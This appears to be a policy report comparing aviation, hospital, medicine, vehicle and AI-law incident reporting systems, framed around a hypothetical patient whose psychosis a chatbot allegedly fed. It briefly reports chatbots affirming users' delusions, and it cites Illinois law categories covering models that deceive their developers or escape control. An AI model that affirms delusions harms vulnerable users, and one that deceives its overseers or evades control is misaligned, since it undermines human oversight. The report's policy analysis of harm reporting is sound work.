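Pilots can report only what they notice, so in 2007 the FAA and the airlines also began to pool data from aircraft through a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). Airlines send pilots' safety reports and flight-recorder data to MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, which removes identifying details and combines the data with radar tracks and weather records.

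Each airline still owns its data, and ASIAS promises that no other participant can access them directly. An airline can compare its own figures with the industry average, but not with a named competitor's. A board of government and industry members must authorise each analysis, and nobody may use the data for punishment. The programme started with seven airlines, or four by MITRE's account. It later grew to 46, which operate over 99% of American airline flights, according to McCollum's *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*.

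One of the programme's studies looked at cases where pilots considered cockpit warnings about mountains wrong or too cautious. Pilots who hear many false warnings may start to ignore real ones. MITRE combined several data sources to find out what set off the warnings when planes were in no danger. In 2022, another analysis led Denver's airport to adopt an approach path angled three degrees away from the one beside it, which reduced collision alarms.

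AI developers could set up a similar system, in which each tells an intermediary what share of its users show signs of psychosis and learns how that compares with the average. They would first have to agree on what counts as a sign and test their flagging systems on the same conversations. Hiding each company's figures would also be harder than it is with 46 airlines, because when fewer developers take part, each can learn more about the others by subtracting its own figure.

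According to ASIAS, the airlines did not agree to let analysts combine different records of the same flight until 2015, eight years after the programme began. An analyst could then read a pilot's account beside the data from that plane's recorder, much as a researcher might read Anna's hospital record beside her chat log. By then, the airlines had seen how MITRE handled simpler data. Hospitals and developers may also find it easier to start by sharing totals and match records only once they trust the intermediary.

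### What the airline programme missed

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) examines why nobody had acted on the danger.

After the accident, ASIAS analysts counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial plane near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. ASIAS had access to such data before the accident but did not actively monitor them. The airline, PSA, took part in the programme but could not see these figures, and the data it could see arrived three to six months late. The Army did not take part.

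Many helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft had set off collision alarms in airliners. When one found out, it changed its procedures. AI developers are in a similar position if hospitals don't tell them which users became ill.

The NTSB concluded that limited access to the data, and limited use of it, had made the danger harder to identify. Even the NTSB needs the ASIAS board's approval to obtain the programme's data after an accident, and again to publish it. The NTSB now wants the FAA to create a public database of close encounters. But secrecy was only part of the problem, because the FAA's own air traffic organisation had much of the data and missed the risk. Controllers at the airport had also proposed moving or removing the helicopter route after a near miss in 2013, but the FAA did neither. An intermediary for chatbot harm would therefore need a duty to look for warning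 signs, and permission to publish them when a developer ignores them.

### What the law protects when a hospital reports

Congress created a confidential reporting system for hospitals in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send reports of errors and near misses to a patient safety organisation (PSO), a body listed by the Department of Health and Human Services that analyses them and advises the hospital. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Patient Safety Organizations and Patient Safety Work Product* bars health insurers and bodies that license or regulate hospitals from becoming PSOs, although a separate unit of a regulator can apply under extra restrictions.

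The rule doesn't exclude AI developers, but a PSO that belongs to a larger company must not have a conflict of interest with the rest of that company. A developer would struggle to meet this condition while patients were suing it.

The Dayton hospital could tell a PSO about Anna without asking her to sign anything. HIPAA treats a PSO as the hospital's business associate and the PSO's safety work as part of the hospital's own operations. The PSO can therefore receive identifiable details that the hospital could not send directly to the developer.

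The Act protects "patient safety work product", which includes reports and analyses that the hospital prepares for the PSO and sends to it, as well as the PSO's own analyses. Lawyers cannot subpoena this material or use it as evidence in a civil case. The protection does not cover original records, as these examples from Anna's case show.

| Document | Could Anna's lawyers obtain it from the hospital? |
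|---|---|
| Her medical record, including notes about the chatbot | Yes |
| Chats that she printed and staff added to her record | Yes |
| A letter of complaint from her sister, which the hospital copied to the PSO | Yes, because the letter exists separately |
| The hospital's analysis, written for the PSO, of why nobody asked about chatbots | No |
| The PSO's advice to the hospital | No |

In a criminal case, a judge can allow the use of work product after reading it privately and finding that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. The Act also forbids hospitals to dismiss or demote staff for reporting in good faith. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses identifiable work product without permission faces a fine of up to $10,000 for each act under the U.S. Code.

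### Whether the findings can reach an AI developer

A PSO may share findings with anyone, provided the findings don't identify the patient, the hospital or the person who reported. Anna's details would have to meet HIPAA's standard for deidentified data, so the PSO would probably have to leave out the water supply. Findings shared this way also lose their legal protection, so an injured user's lawyers could demand them from the developer.

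A separate exception covers reports of problems with products regulated by the Food and Drug Administration, but most chatbots fall outside it, as they do the similar exception under HIPAA.

Two other exceptions may be more useful. The first allows disclosure if every hospital and clinician identified in the work product agrees. The second lets hospitals, but not PSOs, disclose material that neither assesses an identifiable provider's care nor describes what that provider did or failed to do. A hospital could report the chatbot's replies and Anna's symptoms under this exception if it left out her treatment. HIPAA would still apply, so the hospital would need either her signed authorisation or a deidentified account.

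As the Act is worded, material disclosed under these two exceptions stays privileged after the developer receives it. Oddly, this means a report that names the hospital can keep its protection while an anonymous one loses it. The privilege could also ease a developer's fear that every warning it accepts will become evidence against it. But an injured user could not use the report to prove that the developer had been warned. A hospital that wants to keep such proof available can write to the developer separately, using its original records, which the Act does not protect.

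### ECRI's reports on clinical AI

The non-profit ECRI, which helps to run a PSO, has also collected reports of faulty medical devices since 1972 through its Problem Reporting Network. In August 2026 it extended the network to AI, and it now asks hospitals and clinicians to report suspected AI errors, including those caught before they reached a patient.

ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a danger, ECRI sends a hazard report with recommendations to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. The service is free and confidential, but ECRI describes it as a complement to its PSO, so a report to the network may not have the Act's legal privilege.

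ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across AI output that they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Nobody counted how many outputs the respondents' hospitals' AI tools had produced, so the survey can't show how often the tools are wrong. The 35% may be the most worrying figure, because people whose job is to know about errors could not say whether they had seen any.

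It is unclear whether ECRI would accept a report about Anna, because its announcement neither invites nor rules out reports about a patient's own chatbot. The announcement mentions "personal chatbots" among the kinds of AI that people now use, but ECRI asks for errors in tools "used in patient care" and met "in clinical or operational use". *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) describes the scope as clinical AI applications and AI-enabled medical devices, which suggests that ECRI did not have cases like hers in mind. The Dayton hospital would have to ask ECRI, which could remove the doubt by adding one line to its form. ECRI already has the staff to contact manufacturers and regularly does so.

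### Why reports cannot give a rate

The investigation of the Potomac collision shows how much the number of recorded events depends on who records them. The NTSB gathered several sources' counts of close calls between planes and helicopters near the airport.

| Source | Period | Events | Events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public ASRS database | 1988–2024 | 33 | 0.9 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 2011–2023 | 26 | 2.1 |
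| Controllers' compulsory reports | 2013–2024 | 90 | 8.2 |
| Pilots' reports to their airlines | 2020–2024 | 85 | 18 |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | 2021–2024 | 85 | 26 |
| Radar: within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 2021–2024 | 15,214 | 4,700 |

A search of only the ASRS database would have found less than one close call a year. Part of the reason is that fewer than 20% of the reports NASA receives enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. The 4,700 encounters counted by radar include some in which the pilots could see each other and kept safely apart, so not all of them were near disasters. But the radar counts use the same definition every day, whether or not anyone is worried.

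The FAA says people may not report an event because they don't know about ASRS, lack the motivation or think the event too minor. Nobody verifies most of the reports ASRS receives. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far a plane dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's data. The FAA therefore advises against using the reports to measure trends, but recommends them for finding hazards.

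Hospital staff have further reasons not to report. ECRI's *AI Use in Diagnostic Care, Rural Care Access* (2026) ranks failure to recognise and report harm fifth among its ten main patient safety concerns, and a culture of blame eighth. ECRI's chief medical officer told Advisory Board (2026) that when clinicians don't feel safe to speak up, "early warning signs of risk can be overlooked".

For chatbots, the losses multiply. Suppose staff ask 30% of patients about chatbots, recognise half of the cases of harm among those they ask, and report one in five of the cases they recognise. They would report 3% of all cases:

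$$0.30 \times 0.50 \times 0.20 = 0.03$$

If the hospital then began asking every patient, it would report 10%, and its reports would more than triple even though chatbots had become no more harmful. A newspaper story about one company's chatbot could similarly increase reports about that company alone, making its product look worse than its rivals'.

Doctors sometimes infer trends from voluntary reports anyway. In APSF's *The Anesthesia Incident Reporting System (AIRS)*, anaesthetists describe how reports alerted them to a complication of an endoscopic procedure, and doctors then changed the gas they used. The article acknowledges that voluntary reports cannot fully determine how often the complication occurs, but suggests it may have become rarer because few reports have arrived in the past ten years. Doctors may also have stopped reporting a well-known problem.

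One report can still be enough if the recipient can check it. Comparing the pilots' and controllers' charts would have shown that they disagreed, even if only one pilot had noticed. Similarly, a developer that receives a good description of Anna's conversations can test whether its current model still tells people that it has chosen them for a mission.

### Protecting the patient as well as the reporter

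A pilot who writes to NASA usually describes his own conduct. He chooses to report, knows what he has written, and is the main person the report could harm. NASA can remove his name and keep nearly everything useful, because it doesn't matter who missed the X on the pavement.

Anna's psychiatrist would be reporting on someone else. If the hospital uses a PSO, the law does not require anyone to tell Anna about the report. Removing the psychiatrist's name would not protect Anna. Removing Anna's name would not be enough either, because her delusion about the water supply identifies her and is also the evidence. A chatbot reporting system that copied ASRS exactly would therefore protect the psychiatrist instead of Anna.

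The penalty waiver doesn't transfer well either. It gives pilots a strong reason to report, but a psychiatrist has usually broken no rule by treating a patient whom a chatbot harmed. The psychiatrist may instead fear blame for missing the signs, which the PSO privilege addresses better.

ASRS is also designed for near misses. If a plane crashes, NASA hands the report to investigators, who work with real names and the flight recorder. Psychosis caused by a chatbot is equivalent to a crash. A near miss is someone who began to believe the chatbot but stopped before becoming psychotic, perhaps because a friend intervened. These people seldom come to a hospital, so a system meant to cover them would have to take reports from users and families, as the Human Line Project does.

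NASA's follow-up phone calls are the part of its system most worth copying. Its analysts read each report and ask the sender questions before removing the sender's identity. The researchers who received the Human Line Project's reports could not ask questions because the reports came without contact details. An intermediary that could call Anna's psychiatrist might learn which chatbot Anna used, when she stopped sleeping, and whether she would let the developer look at her account.

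An intermediary for chatbot harm should probably keep the contact details for longer than NASA does. NASA returns the strip so that it has no name to leak. But a developer may have questions for the hospital after trying to reproduce the fault, and if the contact details were already gone, nobody could pass those questions on. The intermediary could store the details separately from the report and destroy them when the developer has replied, or after a fixed number of months.

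The hospital should also tell Anna about the report once she is well enough, even where the law doesn't require it, and offer to include her own account. She knows what the chatbot wrote at four in the morning, including anything she hasn't mentioned to her psychiatrist. ECRI already tells everyone who submits a report what its experts found, and a similar letter to Anna would let her know whether anyone had fixed the model.

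## Compulsory reporting by makers, from medicines and cars to AI models

NASA and ECRI rely on voluntary reports, but drug companies and car makers often have to tell a regulator within days of learning that their product may have hurt someone. If AI developers had the same duty, a developer that received a letter about Anna Keller from her psychiatrist would have to report her case to a regulator.

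### Reporting a suspected side effect

Drug companies and regulators agree on common standards through the International Council for Harmonisation. ICH (2025) revised its guideline on reports about individual patients in September 2025. A report is valid if it has four elements:

- an identifiable patient
- an identifiable reporter, such as a doctor
- a suspected medicine
- an adverse event

"Identifiable" has a much weaker meaning here than in privacy law. The company only needs to know that a real patient exists, and an age or a sex is enough. In Anna's case, "a 34-year-old woman became psychotic" would meet the requirement, but "several patients became psychotic" would not.

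The company counts from "day zero", when it first has all four elements. Urgent reports are due within 15 calendar days, according to the regulatory affairs society RAPS. The American rule in the eCFR sets the same deadline for events that are serious and unexpected. A hospital admission counts as serious, and an event is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't mention it. The company can put most other events in periodic summaries.

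The law requires the company to report the event even if it doesn't agree that its drug was the cause. Under the American rule, a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the event, but an injured patient's lawyers might still use it against the company.

Under a privacy paragraph in *Code of Federal Regulations (alpha)*, companies should identify the patient in the report by a unique code instead of a name and address. They include the name of the person who reported the event. The FDA can't release to the public the names of patients, doctors or hospitals, or any geographical identifiers.

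A doctor's report can reach the company by several routes. American doctors can contact the company directly or use MedWatch, the FDA's voluntary reporting programme. In the European Union, a doctor usually reports to the national medicines agency, which enters the case in a shared database called EudraVigilance. The company can retrieve the case from there even if the doctor never contacts it, but no such database exists for chatbots.

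Replacing the patient's name with a code would deprive a chatbot developer of much more information than it does a drug company. Everyone who takes a drug gets the same tablet, so the company already knows what the patient took. The chatbot wrote four months of replies only for Anna, and the developer can't find them from a code. If patients knew which model version they had used, the developer could still count cases by version, much as a drug company looks for a faulty batch.

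### When the hospital must tell the maker

American doctors can usually choose whether to report a drug reaction, but hospitals must follow the FDA's reporting rule for medical devices. A hospital that learns a device may have caused or contributed to a serious injury must tell the manufacturer within 10 working days. If the patient died, it must tell the FDA too. The manufacturer then normally has 30 days to report to the FDA, or five working days if it has to act quickly to prevent a substantial risk to the public.

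The FDA publishes device reports in a searchable database called MAUDE. An entry can include the manufacturer, the type of event and a description of what happened, without the patient's name. An engineer at one company can therefore read about failures in a competitor's product.

The Dayton hospital has no duty to report Anna's case to the chatbot's developer, but it might have one if the FDA regulated the chatbot as a device.

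### Looking for a signal without knowing the number of users

A regulator that collects these reports usually doesn't know how many people used each product, so it can't calculate a rate. It can instead compare what people report about different products. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio. In this invented example, a regulator has 10,000 reports about chatbots.

| | Delusions | Other problems | Total |
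|---|---|---|---|
| One chatbot | *a* = 40 | *b* = 960 | 1,000 |
| All other chatbots | *c* = 90 | *d* = 8,910 | 9,000 |

The ratio compares the share of reports about delusions in the two rows:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)} = \frac{40/1000}{90/9000} = \frac{4\%}{1\%} = 4$$

The share of reports involving delusions is four times as high for this chatbot as for the others (95% confidence interval about 2.8 to 5.8), so chance is an unlikely explanation. Drug regulators often investigate a ratio of 2 or more if there are at least three cases and the result is statistically significant.

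A news story can raise a chatbot's ratio to 4 without the chatbot causing four times as many delusions. Suppose that 10 of the chatbot's 970 reports originally concerned delusions, which gives a ratio of almost exactly 1. A newspaper then runs a story about a man who became deluded while using it, and 30 more families recognise what happened to a relative and report it. Delusions now account for 40 of 1,000 reports, and the ratio is 4. All 30 cases may be real, but families whose relatives used other chatbots had no story to prompt them to report.

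The regulator can check for this by calculating the ratio from reports that arrived before the story. It can also read the reports, since there are only 40.

The ratio can also hide a real problem. If 3,000 users of the same chatbot complained about an unpopular redesign, delusions would fall to 40 out of 4,000 reports, or 1%, and the ratio would drop to 1. The regulator should therefore leave out reports unrelated to health.

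Counting news stories instead of official reports has similar problems. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news coverage, for their case study of chatbots and self-harm. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of the 12, six described individual people, three described safety tests, and three were composite accounts, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The estimated number of harmful conversations in 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025, nearly all from entries that didn't describe an individual case. A company that publishes figures about its users can therefore make its product look much more dangerous than a rival's.

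Mengesha and colleagues suggest estimating the trend in harm separately from the trend in use. If reports of harm double while use triples, harm per user has probably fallen, provided that people are as likely to report it as before. When the data are too poor to show the trend, they recommend saying so instead of giving a number.

### Crashes of cars that partly drive themselves

The closest existing model for compulsory reports about AI is probably the Standing General Order of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator. Since 2021, the order has required named companies to report crashes involving Level 2 driver assistance or automated driving systems. Level 2 systems can steer and control speed, but the driver has to pay attention throughout. Automated driving systems, such as those in Waymo's robotaxis, do all the driving in at least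 some conditions.

Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash is reportable if the driving automation system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The company has five calendar days to report if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was hit. For automated driving systems, companies must also report within five days if any vehicle needed towing, and must report less serious crashes the following month. A company that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

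The five days start when the company has "notice" of the crash. Under the order, even a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit counts as notice, whether or not the company has checked the facts. If chatbot developers had the same rule, a letter from Anna's sister would count as notice.

The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report from October 2026. A Waymo car in Atlanta had stopped for a pickup truck driving the wrong way down a one-way street. As the truck turned, its trailer hit the car. Waymo had to report the crash because its passenger went to hospital with alleged minor injuries. The published version gives the time of day and shows that the car was stationary when it was hit, but it masks the exact date and the street names and doesn't name the passenger.

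NHTSA publishes these reports in monthly data files. It gives the month of each crash but not the day, and withholds the last six digits of the vehicle identification number. Companies may ask it to keep three other items confidential: the version of the driving software, whether the car was in conditions the software was designed for, and the written account of the crash. To hide part of the account, a company must mark the exact words and justify the request.

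Redacted details are often the ones an outside researcher most needs. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report on deaths that appear in the federal files and on how redactions limit what the public can learn from them. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) argues that details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. A chatbot developer would have a better reason to redact its account, which might quote a patient's conversations, but it could use the same redactions to hide what its model said. A regulator should therefore decide separately what to withhold to protect the patient and what to withhold to protect the company.

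The files can't be used to tell which company's cars are safest. NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, notes that companies don't have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars drive. It also warns that a company whose cars send it more data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more of them. Similarly, a chatbot developer with a good system for flagging distress could look worse than one that never checks for it.

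### How the order changed in 2025 and 2026

The version in force since June 2025 reduced the work for companies. It dropped a one-day deadline for the most serious crashes, set a $1,000 damage threshold for many minor ones, and ended monthly reports for companies with nothing to report. Companies also no longer have to report a crash involving a car with a Level 2 system only because a vehicle needed towing. Consumer Reports criticised that change and said NHTSA should have dealt with underreporting instead.

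In May 2026, NHTSA reviewed 14 public comments and left the order unchanged. Some commenters had asked it to collect near misses, the distances cars drive, or independent checks of each report. NHTSA replied in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that near misses would add to companies' work, that the order is meant to give early warning rather than score performance, and that checking reports first would delay them. It plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

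NHTSA expects 9,574 reports and updates a year from about 110 companies. It estimates that each takes two hours, including 20 minutes of a lawyer's time, and that the whole system takes companies 19,208 hours a year. That is roughly the work of ten full-time employees across the industry, which seems a small amount of work for early warning of dangerous defects.

### The EU AI Act and one hospital patient

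AI laws also require companies to report incidents, but most of these laws would not cover Anna's case. Suppose her chatbot runs on one of the most capable models and its developer has annual revenue of several billion dollars, which makes the developer large enough for every law below.

If Anna lives in Aarhus, the EU AI Act applies. Its definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to a person's health that an AI system directly or indirectly causes. A psychosis that puts someone in hospital would probably qualify if a chatbot helped cause it.

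The Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants or forms part of certain regulated products. The provider must report harm to the authority in the country where it happened within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 days if someone died. A general-purpose chatbot used at home is normally not high-risk. The rules for high-risk systems have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

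Article 55 is more useful for Anna. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones, and it has applied since August 2025. The developer must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines of 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health and 10 days for a death. The report should describe the harm and the person or group affected, but the developer doesn't have to name anyone.

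So if the developer knew about Anna and thought its model had probably contributed to her illness, it would very likely have to report her case. But Danish doctors might never hear about the report. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under the two articles go to different authorities, and that nobody is required to combine or publish them.

### Four American state laws

If Anna lives in the United States, the developer's duties depend on state law. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the laws, as worded, apply to any major developer whose models people in those states can use.

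All three laws are mainly about catastrophes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes their definitions of catastrophic risk as virtually identical: a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

Anna's case falls well outside the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The harm has to arise from one incident, so even 60 hospital admissions would not be enough if they came from 60 separate conversations. Agreeing with a delusion would not qualify either, because the model must have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or an act like murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

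The Act has three other kinds of reportable incident: the theft or alteration of a model that leads to death or injury, a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, and "loss of control" of a model that causes death or bodily injury. It would be difficult to argue that the third covers a chatbot that encouraged a suicide, because the developer can still change the chatbot or switch it off. Psychosis alone would also be hard to include, because the incident must cause death or bodily injury.

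Illinois does let members of the public report incidents, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. A psychiatrist in Chicago could use this channel without naming the patient. But the report has to state why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and Anna's illness doesn't qualify. The state must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. All the reports are exempt from freedom of information requests. From 2029, the state will publish only anonymised summaries.

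California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It may also cover some general-purpose chatbots. Its reporting duty applies to adult users as well as minors, although Mills Rodrigo describes the law as focused on protecting minors. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service and how they respond to suicidal thoughts. The reports must not include personal information. If Anna had mentioned suicide and the chatbot had shown her a crisis line, the operator would count one more referral. The state would not learn whether she called the line or ended up in hospital.

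| Law | Does Anna's hospital stay count? | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Almost certainly not, because of the kind of system | The provider, to a national authority | 15 days, or 10 for a death | No name required |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Probably, if the model contributed | The developer, to the AI Office | Without undue delay; 15 days under the code | The harm and the person or group affected, without a name |
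| California SB 53 | No | The developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | None required |
| California SB 243 | No, but a suicide referral does | The chatbot's operator, to the Office of Suicide Prevention | Yearly, from July 2027 | Forbidden |
| New York RAISE Act | No | The developer, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | None required |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | The developer, to the state emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours | None required |

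The three state laws on catastrophic risk also require faster warnings in some emergencies. Illinois gives developers 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This requirement covers only incidents that already qualify under the Act, so it would not help a suicidal user.

### A developer can't report what it doesn't know

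Widening the American definitions to include psychiatric harm would not be enough, because all the duties to report individual incidents fall on companies and start only when the company learns what happened. In Illinois, for example, the 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If Anna stops writing on 14 March, the developer does not learn what happened to her, so it breaks no law by not reporting it.

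Car makers have the same problem, even though a car can detect a crash. Consumer Reports describes two fatal crashes that the NTSB investigated, both involving Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance. Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed the collection to report crashes. It learned of the death in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, when investigators called.

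A law that requires a company to report only what it knows can also discourage it from finding out more. NHTSA requires car makers to update a report when they receive new information, but not to look for it. The European code of practice for AI models goes a little further by expecting developers to look for incidents in places such as news reports and social media, and to tell users and others how to report them. This search might uncover a case that was in the news, but most patients' cases are never covered there.

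### Proposals to close the gap

On 24 April, the American Medical Association (AMA) called on Congress to strengthen safeguards for chatbots (AMA, *Top stories of Advocacy Update*, 2026). In letters to three groups of lawmakers, it asked them to require continuous safety monitoring and adverse event reporting. It also wanted clear consent for the use of people's data and limits on how long companies keep that data.

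The AMA's announcement leaves open who should report, to whom and how quickly. It also focuses on chatbots in mental health care, and a law limited to products sold for that purpose would not cover Anna's case, which began with her asking for help with lesson plans. The limits on keeping data could also conflict with reporting. If the developer had to delete chats after 60 days, most of the messages from before Anna's admission would be gone by the time her psychiatrist reported it. A law could deal with this by requiring the developer to preserve a patient's chats once it receives a report that identifies her account.

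Congress could also require developers to look for harm. Consumer Reports has proposed that car companies able to receive data from their vehicles should have to identify and report crashes. A chatbot developer can read its logs, so a similar rule would require it to search them for users in trouble.

A third possibility is to copy the device rule and require hospitals to report suspected harm from chatbots. This is the only one of the three options under which the developer would reliably learn about the hospital stay. Hospitals could report to the developer directly, or to an intermediary that sends each case to the right company.

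The amount of work involved in reporting depends mostly on what triggers a report. OpenAI's published rate implies that about 630,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If each of them required a report that took two hours, as NHTSA estimates for a crash, OpenAI would need more than 31,000 full-time staff to write them. Hospitals would send far fewer reports. A hundred hospitals that found cases at Vanderbilt's rate would send 840 a year, which is less than one full-time job. Even if staff began asking every patient about chatbots and found ten times as many cases, the total would be smaller than the number of crash reports that NHTSA expects. Asking the patients would probably take hospitals more time than writing the reports.

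Developers can reasonably object that many people with psychosis use chatbots and would have become ill anyway. A car crash happens at a clear moment, and the car's software can often record whether it was on during the 30 seconds before. Psychosis that develops over months has no similar window. Suppose a hospital admits 400 people with psychosis in a year, and 40% of them had recently used a chatbot. A rule that covered every user would produce 160 reports, most of them probably coincidences. The better rule is the one for medicines, under which a doctor reports a case because she suspects a connection. Her suspicion may be wrong, so regulators should not publish counts of these reports as if they were counts of harm.

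The European duty for high-risk systems requires more evidence of causation. The provider has to report once it has established a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A developer could argue for a long time that no such link exists in a case like Anna's. NHTSA avoids this argument by requiring companies to report allegations, and then investigates the serious ones itself.

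A duty to search the logs is the hardest of these proposals to defend. To find out which users went to hospital, a developer would have to scan everyone's conversations for signs of illness, and perhaps write to people who had stopped using the product. Drug companies already have a limited duty of this kind, since regulators expect them to check their own websites for mentions of side effects, but people don't usually confide in those websites. If users knew that a remark about suicide could end up in a government file, some would stop mentioning it, even to a chatbot that would have told them to get help.

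Compulsory reports from hospitals involve less surveillance because they start with a doctor who already knows the patient. They could still make patients more guarded. Someone who believes the authorities are watching her through a chatbot is unlikely to be reassured to learn that her psychiatrist must report her use of it. The report should therefore identify the patient by a code, as reports on medicines do, and give the name of the product, the month and the suspected harm. If a new law required it, the hospital could send this information without asking Anna. It should ask her separately, when she is well enough to decide, whether the developer may open her chats.
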